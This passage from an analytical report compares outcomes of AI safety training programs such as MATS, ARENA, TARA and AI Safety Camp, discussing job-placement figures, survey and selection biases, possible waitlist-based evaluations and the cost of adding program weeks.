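LASR Labs reports the highest figure but doesn't say how many people that figure covers. It counts people who have "gone on to work" in the field, which could include someone who took a job and later left. MATS counts people who work in the field now, so its 75% is stricter in that respect.

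The figures for the 2024 extension cover only 18 of its 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work and three had no job. The true share working full-time in the field could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on what the other 18 fellows were doing. The full-time count also includes independent researchers, who made up a third of the respondents and whose income is often insecure and dependent on grants.

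Many fellows hadn't got what they hoped for. Jobs at leading AI companies were a common goal, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. One person did join such a company, but in a technical role outside safety. In the survey at the end of the extension, between 30% and 50% of the 16 respondents raised worries about taking large personal and professional risks to enter the field, or about visas, funding or their fit for research. These fellows finished in 2024, and the job market may have changed a lot since.

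TARA (2026) tracked 15 of its pilot's 19 graduates, and nine of those 15 (60%) had found a role or fellowship. If the four untracked graduates had found nothing, the share would fall to 47%. TARA counts getting into a fellowship as a success, which makes sense for a course meant to prepare people for one, but a fellowship is easier to get than a job.

Six ARENA participants had job offers, but all six received them before the course began, so the offers are almost no evidence of what it achieved. At most, news of their acceptance to ARENA might have helped some of them in the weeks before the course. Better evidence is that two participants had entered hiring processes as a direct result of being at ARENA or its shared office. Another four were in hiring processes that had started in other ways, and eight more were applying for jobs. ARENA counted all this on the last day of the five-week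 course, when it had hardly had time to affect anyone's career.

Participants also value things that job figures don't measure. When ARENA asked the 26 what they had gained most from the course, 18 mentioned machine learning skills and 12 mentioned connections in the field. In MATS's 2024 survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through the program. But 15% reported none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about, and one former fellow said the experience had made them feel they didn't belong in the field.

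### Why these results don't rank the lengths

The table is not good evidence that thirteen weeks work better than twelve, or twelve better than fourteen Saturdays, because the programs choose very different people. ARENA offered places to about 5% of its applicants, while TARA admitted 21 of 46, or 46%. Some people admitted to a highly selective program would find a job in the field without it.

A selective fellowship can have a larger share of its alumni working in AI safety than a part-time course does and still add fewer people to the field. Suppose 75 of every 100 fellowship alumni work in AI safety, but 65 would have done so anyway. The fellowship has then added 10 people. If 47 of every 100 course graduates work in the field and 20 would have without the course, it has added 27. The figures of 65 and 20 are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

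Programs with similar admission rates aren't necessarily comparable. MATS and ARENA both accept around one applicant in twenty, but some MATS applicants have already been through ARENA. People who attend several programs also count as successes for more than one of them. Someone who completed TARA, joined SPAR, won a place at MATS and then found a job could appear in all three programs' results. No single program could fairly take full credit for that career, and adding up the programs' figures would count it three times.

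Job outcomes also depend on the length of follow-up. Someone who leaves ARENA without a job may have one a few months later, while MATS's older alumni have had several years to find one or to leave the field.

Surveys add another bias, because people with good news are more likely to reply. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey says the results are best treated as an upper limit on the program's effect. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organisations. Its breakdown puts the share at between 83% and 100% for every group of fellows, but its summary says 50% to 80% or more.

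*Impact Analyst* (2026), a MATS job notice, describes the organization's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst is supposed to estimate what difference an additional fellow or mentor makes, instead of just counting what alumni have done.

### A fairer comparison

The closest thing to a published outside evaluation is a 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy. They looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended three of the camp's online rounds. Twenty-one had published their first research on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin found eight who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

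Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all rounds and received 24 replies. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, which is the kind of figure that programs usually advertise, but only four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start. The eight people who may have changed direction are 8% of those tracked, and Holton and Yagudin estimated that overall, 5% to 10% of participants became researchers who otherwise would not have.

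The assessment had no comparison group, so this is still a judgement about what would have happened without the camp. AI Safety Camp commissioned the work, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Even so, the assessment shows that the share of alumni in a field can be much larger than the share who are there because of a program.

A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. An organiser would choose the outcome in advance, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and look up both groups on the same date. Public profiles would show most people's jobs, so the result wouldn't depend on who answered a survey. No program appears to have published a comparison like this.

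MATS could do this with its summer 2026 applicants. It made offers to 126 people and put another 63 on a waiting list, all of whom at least one group of mentors had ranked. If 75% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in the field after 18 months, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With two groups of 27, roughly the size of an ARENA run, the margin would be about 25 points and the same difference could easily be due to chance, so smaller programs would need to combine several runs.

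The waiting list would be an imperfect comparison group. Mentors put the applicants they liked best at the top, so the two groups would differ somewhat from the start, and anyone who later got a place would have to count as a participant. Some of the others would probably join LASR Labs or another program, so the comparison would measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option, which is what an applicant with several choices wants to know.

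It also wouldn't show whether the strongest fellows benefit, because they are far above the cut-off. Organisers may care most about these fellows if a few of them do most of the important work. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Even a good comparison of this kind would only show whether a program works at its current length. To learn whether two more weeks help, an organiser would need to run programs of both lengths with similar participants. MATS will soon come close to this, because its ten-week program ended on 4 December 2026 and a twelve-week one starts in January. The mentors and the season will differ, but the organisation and weekly stipend are much the same. If MATS follows up with both groups a year after they finish, it will have better evidence about length than any program has published.

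### What extra weeks cost the organiser

TARA's pilot cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or A$899 for each of its 21 participants. The program would normally cost much more, but volunteers or people paid from other grants organised it, and both venues were free. The organisers estimate that each additional participant would have cost A$382, until they needed another teaching assistant. Adding another Saturday would also be fairly cheap, since nobody needs housing.

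Extra weeks are much more expensive in a residential fellowship. Two more weeks at MATS cost $3,200 per fellow in stipends alone, or $384,000 for a group of 120, and MATS also pays for housing and meals. One such extension costs as much as several hundred places on a course as cheap as TARA's pilot. Funding those places instead would be worthwhile only if the organisers could find enough suitable people and volunteers, and if a place helped each participant nearly as much as two extra weeks would help a fellow.

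ARENA falls somewhere between the two, but it hasn't published a cost per participant. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended an £817,200 grant for the program without saying how many runs or participants it would cover. ARENA pays no stipends, so an extra week would cost it less per person than it would cost MATS. Participants would have to cover the difference themselves, and a sixth week would cost the engineer on $150,000 another $2,880 in lost pay.
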